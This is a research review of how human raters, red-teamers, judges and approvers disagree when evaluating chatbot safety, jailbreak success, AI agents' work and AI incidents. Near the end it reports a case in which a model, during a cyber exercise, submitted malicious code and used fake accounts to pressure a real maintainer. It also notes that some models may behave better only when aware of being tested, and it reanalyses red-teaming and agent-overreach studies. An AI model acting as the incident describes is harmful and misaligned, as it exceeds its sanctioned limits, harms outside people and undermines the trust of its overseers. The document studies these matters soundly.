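Psychiatrists are a demanding test of how far trained raters differ, because they share a professional education and a chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal user can be fatal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score the same 360 chatbot responses about mental health, then interviewed them about their reasons.

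### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users whose problems ranged from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how serious each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, scoring practice responses and discussing where their scores differed. Each psychiatrist then scored every response alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

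Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves, ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The average score was 3.9, so the responses may have been fairly alike, which alone would lower the correlation. Still, any two of the psychiatrists gave different scores 62% to 69% of the time, and their scores were 0.8 to 1 point apart on average.

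| Average score | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Four other quality factors | 4.21 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Across all factors, the most lenient psychiatrist (A) scored 0.55 points higher than the strictest (C). This gap understates their disagreement because C scored about 0.9 points lower than A on the six quality factors but 0.4 points higher on the two harm factors, and these differences partly cancel. B and C look almost equally strict overall, but they gave different scores in 69% of comparisons, with B scoring higher slightly more often than C.

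The printed rubric defines a 5 on the harm factors as no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least harm of the three. Jafari and colleagues read the scores the other way round. They conclude that C found the responses both more dangerous and less adequate, which they treat as a sign of a unified clinical outlook. If the rubric is right, C thought the responses were mostly safe but short on empathy and unclear about a chatbot's limits, which could also be a coherent outlook, though not the one the paper describes.

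The psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis and suicide. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. This distance averaged 0.60 both for responses that might reinforce hallucinations and for those that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. There were only 36 responses on each topic, so the true gap between suicide and ADHD could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.26. Still, seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

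### Whether the psychiatrists disagreed on principle

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and passed responses that were safe but limited. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a cold, generic answer as a failure even if it was safe. C looked for awareness of the user's culture and for an explicit statement of what a chatbot can't do.

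Jafari and colleagues argue that these are legitimate clinical philosophies that more training or discussion would not reconcile. The 90-minute session had not reconciled them, and the researchers suspect that much longer discussion would produce conformity rather than better judgment. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and the researchers also doubt that there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover.

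Jafari and colleagues' best example is boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI would earn a high score. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Anyone could test C's rule using the released data, because the other 28 responses should be the ones that came closest to giving such a reminder.

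However, the rating scale may have caused part of this disagreement. Its description of a 2 combines having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, and A and C may have scored such responses differently for that reason. Scoring the disclaimer and the referral separately might remove much of the disagreement without anyone changing their clinical views.

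Jafari and colleagues also infer from a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 on boundaries that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But alpha can also be negative when some raters consistently score higher than others. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and the third a 4, alpha would be about −0.5. The intraclass correlation on boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together, and the negative alpha probably arose because some of them scored higher overall than others.

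Some scores may reflect a general impression of the response more than a separate judgment of each factor. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, although the two factors are quite different. The psychiatrists also rated each response only once, so nobody knows how many scores they would have changed on another day.

The biggest limit is that there were only three raters. If psychiatrists' average scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation across the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.8 points. We also can't tell whether C's view of disclaimers is common or rare. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. It is good evidence that experts can differ systematically even after training together, but the claim that better scales or instructions could not bring them closer is untested.

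### Larger pools of raters

With more raters, researchers can tell a widespread view from one person's habit. In the DICES dataset of 2023, an influential early example, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used it to investigate why raters disagree. They modelled each person's verdicts with a simple set of rules, such as flagging a conversation if the user mentions violence, and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' verdicts.

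Some raters apparently misread the task. They were told to judge whether the chatbot's reply was safe, but they flagged conversations in which only the user had said something harmful. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter. The first group needs clearer instructions, while the others may have a reasonable objection to the policy. The method infers rules from verdicts alone, so it can't prove that a rater misread the instructions rather than chose to ignore them.

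Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected about 32,000 responses from 637 raters on 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts for *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of image safety. They recruited raters from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and distributed the images at random within each group, about 50 to each person. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

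Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24. But Rastogi and colleagues had chosen contested images, giving priority to those whose six existing verdicts were evenly split. Raters would probably agree more often on an ordinary stream of images.

Demographic differences were real but small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. In most groups, people agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with outsiders, so most of the disagreement must come from differences between individuals. When raters instead estimated how harmful others would find an image, the gender figure fell to 0.52 and the race figure to 0.53.

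Small average differences can still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Among 450 images that might show bias, they found 24 to 28 such images (about 5% to 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups. For those images, the outcome depends on who is on the panel, even when five raters' scores are averaged.

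They also compared the majority verdict of trained raters with two automated classifiers. The raters flagged 24% of the images, one classifier 25% and the other 34%. Despite these fairly similar rates, all three agreed on only 60% of the images.

Graded scales also add variation, because people may use the same number for different degrees of harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, checked whether trained raters were more likely to have called an image unsafe when a group gave it a higher score. This link was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. For East Asian raters, the likelihood did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Treating a 3 from them as worse than a 2 could therefore be a mistake if the aim is to apply the trained raters' guidelines.

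The ranking of groups changed when Mishra and colleagues used the other raters' scores as the answer key instead. Measured against that key, Black raters' scores had the weakest link to the answers, and they were the worst at separating safe from unsafe images. Their skill hadn't changed, but they agreed less with the other raters than with the trained raters' guidelines. These results describe groups and don't show how much individuals varied.

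*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,372 comments that the same raters left on the images. One image, generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man, looked like a man covered in blood. Raters marked it as violent 28 times and as not harmful four times. Some commented that the prompt made clear it was paint, and others that people who saw the image without the prompt would think it was blood. Telling raters whether to consider the prompt could settle that disagreement. A third of the raters left no comments, so their reasons are unknown.

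AI annotators also disagree about safety. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the labels. Citing earlier research in which models disagreed less than people did, they suggest that a new group of human annotators might change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels. They extrapolated this estimate from the models' disagreement and did not have people relabel the data.

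### Differences between attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on both attackers and judges in an early red-teaming project at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from language models. The researchers assigned the models at random, and the attackers did not know which one they had.

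Ganguli and colleagues compared attackers using the same program for all of them, which scored how harmful the model's worst reply was. Some attackers were clearly more effective than others, and about 50 attackers made roughly 80% of all attempts. Attackers chose their own topics, so some of the difference in effectiveness may come from picking easier targets. Some also reused templates, such as asking for an insult that starts with a particular letter, which let them finish more tasks for the same pay. Adjusting for the most prolific attackers and for differences in effectiveness did not change the main findings about which models were harder to attack.

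Newer research has added little on how much human attackers differ. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports 82 attempts by 20 people in sessions of about 45 minutes. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. With about four attempts per person, chance alone would give individual success rates a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so the study can hardly distinguish skilled attackers from lucky ones. The overall success rate also depends on how the ambiguous attempts are judged, from 63% if they all count as failures to 80% if they all count as successes.

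*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of instructions affects red-teaming, but its new experiments are simulations without human participants. The paper presents them as a reason to run human studies, not as a substitute for them.

### Differences between human judges

Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 randomly sampled attempts. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers on a five-point scale of success was low, with a kappa of only 0.32. Reducing the scores to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's verdict raised it to 0.55. Attackers reported success in about 35% of all attempts. If the reviewers counted a similar share as successful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two of them would disagree on about one attempt in five.

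The study's finding about model size also depended on the judge. Attackers' ratings of their own success indicated that larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones, but the scoring program's results indicated that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

Weidinger and colleagues introduced STAR, a red-teaming method, in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, annotators gave graded scores with written reasons, and arbitrators reviewed disagreements to decide the final label. The final labels alone therefore don't show how much the annotators differed.

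For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same model responses and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one flagged 161 responses as harmful and the other only 103. The published agreement figures imply that there were 1,050 responses:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator flags** | 93 | 68 |
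| **First annotator passes** | 10 | 879 |

The first annotator judged 15.3% of responses harmful, and the second judged 9.8% harmful. The first annotator flagged the response in 68 of their 78 disagreements, so the two probably differ mainly in their threshold for harm. The paper calls the second annotator "stricter", apparently because that person required more before calling a response harmful.

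### How a judge's errors change the attack success rate

The effect of a judge's errors on the attack success rate follows from a formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of attacks succeed. A judge who recognises 60% of the successes and mistakes 0.5% of the failures for successes would report a success rate of 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.005, or 3.5%. A judge who recognises 95% of the successes and mistakes 4% of the failures for successes would report 8.6%, about two and a half times as much for the same attacks. Nearly half of the second judge's reported successes would be false alarms, because failed attacks outnumber successful ones by 19 to 1.

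A team that knows a judge's error rates can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing the result by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the second judge, this is (8.55 − 4) / (95 − 4), which equals the true rate of 5%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the model in question.

Error rates did differ between models in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, whose eight judges were programs, not people. Although the judges split on only 112 of the 1,040 responses, two of them ranked the two models under attack, Llama-2 and Llama-3, in opposite orders. The following counts for those two judges come from the published rates and error totals, with one person's labels as the reference:

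| | Llama-2 (520 responses) | Llama-3 (520 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks according to the human annotator | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| **HarmBench classifier** | | |
| Successes found | 17 of 22 | 10 of 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Measured success rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| **OpenAI Moderation** | | |
| Successes found | 7 of 22 | 6 of 26 |
| False alarms | 11 | 34 |
| Measured success rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |

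The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-3 look safer because it missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on that model, mostly ones involving fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable because it raised 34 false alarms, nearly all on refusals. It judges a response without seeing the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A human judge could also make errors that vary by model, for instance by knowing less about the topics on which one model tends to fail.

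The reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only OpenAI Moderation's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other, and the difference in the human labels could easily be due to chance.

The choice of judge mattered much less when differences were large. Wan and colleagues also compared two attack methods, one that adds machine-generated text to the prompt and one that disables a model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal workings. All eight judges found the second far more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. The choice of judge matters most when attacks rarely succeed or the systems perform similarly.

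Even with the same judge, the cut-off can change the success rate. One of the programs scored responses from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted every score of 3 or more as a success, the success rate was 4.6%, but it fell to 1.3% when they counted only a 5.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a published comparison in which one attack method got one response per prompt and the other got 392, of which only one had to succeed. If a judge had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and made each error independently, it would wrongly report a success for about 86% of prompts whose 392 responses were all harmless.

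### Which studies assigned cases at random

Most of these studies had several raters or judges review the same items, so they didn't need random assignment. Only Rastogi et al. and Ganguli et al. randomly assigned what individual people worked on.

| Study | Who gave verdicts or made attacks | Who got which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Everyone rated the same 360 responses |
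| DICES | 123 raters | Everyone rated the same 350 conversations |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 raters | Random within demographic groups, about 50 images each |
| Ganguli and colleagues, attacks | 324 attackers | Random models, but attackers chose the topics |
| Ganguli and colleagues, reviews | 3 reviewers per attempt | A random sample of 1,000 attempts |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 2 annotators | Both labelled the same responses |
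| Oesterling and colleagues, BeaverTails | 5 language models | All labelled the same responses |
| Wan and colleagues | 8 programs | All judged the same 1,040 responses |

The image ratings come closest to the data that economists have on judges and patent examiners. They are public, so a researcher could calculate how much individual raters differ in leniency. Each person saw only about 50 images, so if raters flag about 30% of them on average, chance alone would give their flag rates a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too much to judge any one rater fairly. But with 637 raters, an analyst could subtract the chance variation and still detect real differences in leniency with a standard deviation as small as 3 points. The result would apply to paid volunteers rating contested images, and raters working through a company's ordinary queue might differ more or less.

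## What has been measured among people who approve agents' work and review incidents

Someone who approves an AI agent's work may have to find a fault that nothing on the screen indicates. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in a coding agent's work and measured how often programmers found them.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised the agent on six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed the automatic checks. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke one written requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before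 handing the work over.

The approvers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would have caught few of the failures.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases this extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. A log that records only whether an approver ran a test would make many of these reviews look more careful than they were.

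### Whether some programmers reliably find more

If outcomes depend on which programmer approves the code, some people should fix both of their hidden defects and others should fix neither. Of the 35 people with two results, 16 fixed one defect and missed the other. The remaining 12 fixes must have come from six people who fixed both, so 13 people fixed neither.

If everyone had the same 40% chance of fixing any defect, 16% of people (0.4 × 0.4) would fix both. The table compares the real counts with that assumption and with two others:

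| | Fixed both | Fixed one | Fixed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| Everyone has a 40% chance | 5.6 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Chances differ by Python skill, as in the study | 5.8 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Half have a 60% chance and half 20% | 7 | 14 | 14 |

The data are compatible both with no differences between programmers and with a pool in which half are three times as good as the rest. The best estimate of the standard deviation between people's true success rates is about 11 percentage points, but plausible values run from 0 to about 30. With around six equally hard defects per person, 35 programmers would probably be enough to distinguish a pool with no differences from one in which half are three times as good.

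Some defects were much harder than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent's code merged back-to-back classes that should have stayed separate. Someone who fixed the first and missed the second may be an average reviewer. After subtracting the variation expected from chance, the tasks' success rates have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, so the task probably mattered more than the programmer, though the estimates for both are imprecise.

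The best evidence of lasting differences between reviewers is that those with more Python skill fixed a larger share of their defects. People who called themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Skill changes slowly, so if this pattern is real, it matters who approves the code. But there were only six beginners, who fixed two of their 12 defects, and fixing two more would have raised their rate to 33%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an organisation that picks its heaviest agent users as approvers may not get better reviews.

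The same person's care also varied during the session. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions turned out. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their checking about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed.

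The same approver may be stricter right after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people and the groups had different mixes of tasks.

### Different ideas of a finished job

Approvers can also reach different verdicts because they want different things from the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. In completed attempts, the person and agent together made errors in one of nine pizza orders and in ten of 12 comparisons of annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. Several participants changed their idea of a correct answer as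 the agent worked. One noticed an error in a result but decided it was acceptable. A colleague who rejected the same result would not necessarily have been more skilled.

Approvers' checking habits differ too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that some treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Anyone who relied on the supplied checks this way would have missed every hidden defect in the programming study. The interviews did not measure how much these differences change outcomes.

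### Approving actions nobody asked for

A clearer measure of disagreement comes from people without a software background. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a personal assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each action separately. Because they all judged the same actions, the published counts give the disagreement rate directly:

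| Unrequested action | Approved by (of 34) | Chance that two users disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 | 21% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 | 47% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 | 47% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 | 47% |
| Read private messages | 12 | 47% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 | 45% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 | 34% |

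On average, two users would disagree on 41% of these actions, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. A second group, of 44 people, decided only on actions that an automated reviewer had passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. Two people in that group would disagree on 45% of the actions on average.

Much of this disagreement is legitimate because the users were deciding about their own money and messages. Someone who wants cheap travel insurance, for example, makes no mistake by approving it. The same disagreement would be harder to defend among employees who approve an agent's actions on behalf of a customer or an employer.

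The counts alone don't show whether some users are permissive in general. Four actions each had exactly 12 approvals, which could have come from the same 12 people or from a different 12 each time. Users would differ mainly in how many actions they approve if the 12 were the same, and mainly in which actions they approve if the 12 changed. Yan kept each participant's decisions, so an analyst could check.

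A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they told the assistant to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of their policies were alike but left the decision for later. They differed most on private information, where 23 people chose "ask", ten "never" and two "allow". Two people drawn at random would have picked different rules for private information about half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for spending.

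In the rule-writing group, 60% of the unrequested actions went through, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action separately. Users in the rule-writing group had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through. Yan added some participants to this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among those assigned at random. The actions had no real consequences, which may have made people more relaxed about approving them.

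Of the 35 rule-writers, 33 approved at least one unrequested action, but this figure is weak evidence about individuals because all 31 people the assistant asked about the airport call approved it. The group's changes of mind are more informative. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should ever do things like reading private messages without a request. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later had to decide on a matching action, and in 24 of them the person approved it. The same reviewer can therefore reach different verdicts on a general rule and on a concrete request.

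### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Approvers often see an AI's proposed answer before they form their own view, as do judges deciding whether to override a bail algorithm. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 paid online workers, far more people than in the experiments on agents. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and decided whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each one was right. The researchers scored the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four of those seven figures were wrong.

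How much the outcome depended on the worker varied with the kind of error. The shares of workers who caught each kind imply the following results for two workers drawn at random:

| Error in the AI's suggestion | Caught by | One catches it, one misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled number | 82% | 30% | 3% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% | 35% | 5% |
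| Number that breaks the definitions in the instructions | 31% | 43% | 48% |

When spotting an error required understanding the definitions, two workers who agreed had usually both missed it. A second opinion from the same pool would have left nearly half of these errors in place.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their verdicts better than their demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

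Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, so they were partly stricter rather than more skilled. This strictness may explain part of their higher accuracy, because four of the seven suggestions in the test were wrong. A worker who rejected everything would score 57%, and one who accepted everything would score 43%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, wrongly rejecting correct suggestions would lower the sceptics' accuracy much more, and they might be the less accurate group. An organisation that wants to hire sceptical reviewers should first test them on cases with a realistic error rate.

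The design of the task also changed people's cut-offs. Workers rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, when they had to type in the correct value after each rejection. Approvers who must write a justification for each rejection might also reject fewer. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start instead of three correct ones.

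These results compare groups of workers, not individuals. As with the image raters, seven scored tables are too few to judge any one worker, but the pool is probably large enough to show real differences between workers with a standard deviation as small as 5 points.

### Judging what went wrong

Incident reviewers judge how serious an event was and what caused it, usually from records and after learning the outcome. Doctors who review hospital deaths do much the same. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 trained internists use a structured form to complete 383 reviews of 111 deaths at US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated about 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, but the reliability of these ratings was only 0.34.

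The comparison with AI incidents is imperfect. Hospital reviewers share a long professional education and know a good deal about what normally happens to such patients. AI incident reviewers have less shared training and know less about what normally happens, but they may have a complete log of what the system did. Both must imagine what would have happened if the patient had received better care, or if the model had behaved better or the set-up had been safer.

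People describe systems more consistently than they judge blame. For Yan's study, three people independently classified 120 software tools by what the tools do, such as deleting or spending, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. An incident database might therefore have consistent labels for the type of system involved but much less consistent ones for severity or cause, and a single agreement figure for all its labels would hide the difference.

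### Two verdicts on one cyber test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI and Anthropic each investigated the incident and published their conclusions, which is rare.

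AISI and Anthropic both concluded that the model had gone beyond the exercise and involved real people. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often assumed its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. In reruns, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

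XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both bodies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. If training made the difference, the newer models should also behave better outside tests, whereas an improvement that came from noticing the test may disappear in real use.

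AISI and Anthropic's agreement on what the model did is weaker evidence than agreement between two reviewers who worked separately. They published on the same day, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) had quoted Anthropic in August as looking forward to partnering with AISI to learn more. Both also had a stake in the outcome, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had chosen to run the exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. One event can show that two bodies can agree on what a model did but disagree about why, but it can't show how often this happens.

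Verdicts on incidents also change as evidence comes in. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In July, according to Forkast, Anthropic described a separate set of break-ins by its own models as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic had investigated further in between, so this is not strictly an occasion difference. A comparison of two incident reviewers is fair only if both had the same evidence.

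An incident has to be found before anyone can review it, so differences in how organisations search could affect their incident counts as much as differences between their reviewers. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

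### Records for a study of incident reviewers

A leniency study needs the cases that reviewers dismissed as well as those they accepted. If a public database lists only accepted incidents, nobody can calculate what share of reports each editor accepted. A company's queue of flagged conversations is more suitable, provided the company keeps dismissed cases and assigns routine ones at random.

Besides the assignment log, the company would have to record each reviewer's verdict on severity and cause before any discussion with colleagues. The record should also include the version of the criteria that applied and the evidence the reviewer had at the time. Otherwise, a change in the criteria or in the available evidence could look like a difference between reviewers.

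Serious incidents are too rare for comparing reviewers' overall rates, and they tend to go to the same few senior staff. It would work better to have reviewers read the same closed case files, with the original verdict and any later findings removed. If six reviewers each read the same 30 files, their 180 readings would yield 450 pairwise comparisons. That should be enough for a first estimate of how often reviewers disagree, and whether they disagree more about an incident's severity or its cause.

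## Finding out whether verdicts were right and what they caused

When a reviewer rejects a code change that an AI agent wrote, the change never goes live, so nobody learns whether it would have caused a fault. The same is true of a command that an approver blocks. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the reviewers' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Pneumonias that radiologists missed were discovered because the untreated patients got sicker, but a wrongly blocked change has no visible effect that would distinguish it from a correctly blocked one.

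A company can sometimes check directly whether rejected changes would have caused harm by running a random sample of them in an isolated test environment. This works less well when the harm depends on real users or outside systems. If the company assigns cases to reviewers at random, differences between reviewers offer another way to find out.

### How lenient reviewers reveal hidden outcomes

Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 agent-written changes at random, and the team records which of the merged changes cause a fault within a month:

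| | Strict reviewer | Middle reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged, of 1,000 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| Merged changes that caused a fault | 42 | 56 | 72 |
| Share of merged changes that caused a fault | 6% | 7% | 8% |

Because changes were assigned at random, each reviewer's 1,000 changes contained about the same number of faulty ones. Anywhere from none to all of the strict reviewer's 300 rejected changes could have been faulty, so the total could be anything from 42 to 342. The lenient reviewer rejected only 100 changes, which narrows the range to between 72 and 172.

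An analyst can get a single figure by extending the trend. The share of merged changes that are faulty rises by one percentage point for every 10-point increase in a reviewer's merge rate, so if a reviewer merged everything, about 9% of the changes, or 90, would be faulty. On that estimate, the strict reviewer stopped 48 faulty changes and rejected 252 sound ones.

### Judges who overruled an algorithm

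*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the same idea to test whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

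An algorithm scores that risk from the defendant's age, criminal record and charges, and recommends detention in about 16% of cases. Judges can overrule it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge may overrule the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people overall, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement is a test of the judge's skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but released a different share of them would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm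 in this comparison.

Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, and nobody knows what these defendants would have done if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about them.

Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by extrapolating from lenient judges. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate for that group against the share of it the judge released. They extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm would have released. They repeated the calculation at a range of cut-off scores to cover every judge's release rate, then subtracted the algorithm's misconduct rate from each judge's and allowed for chance in the results.

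In the example of the three code reviewers, suppose a risk score classes 700 of every 1,000 changes as low-risk. The lenient reviewer merged all 700 of these, and 28 caused a fault. A program that merged only the low-risk changes would therefore let in about 28 faulty ones. The strict reviewer also merged 700 changes but let in 42 faulty ones, so the program would have done better at the same merge rate.

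In the bail study, most judges also did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, with the same two figures in the abstract.

Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This is an estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. But the averages also suggest that many judges chose badly. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

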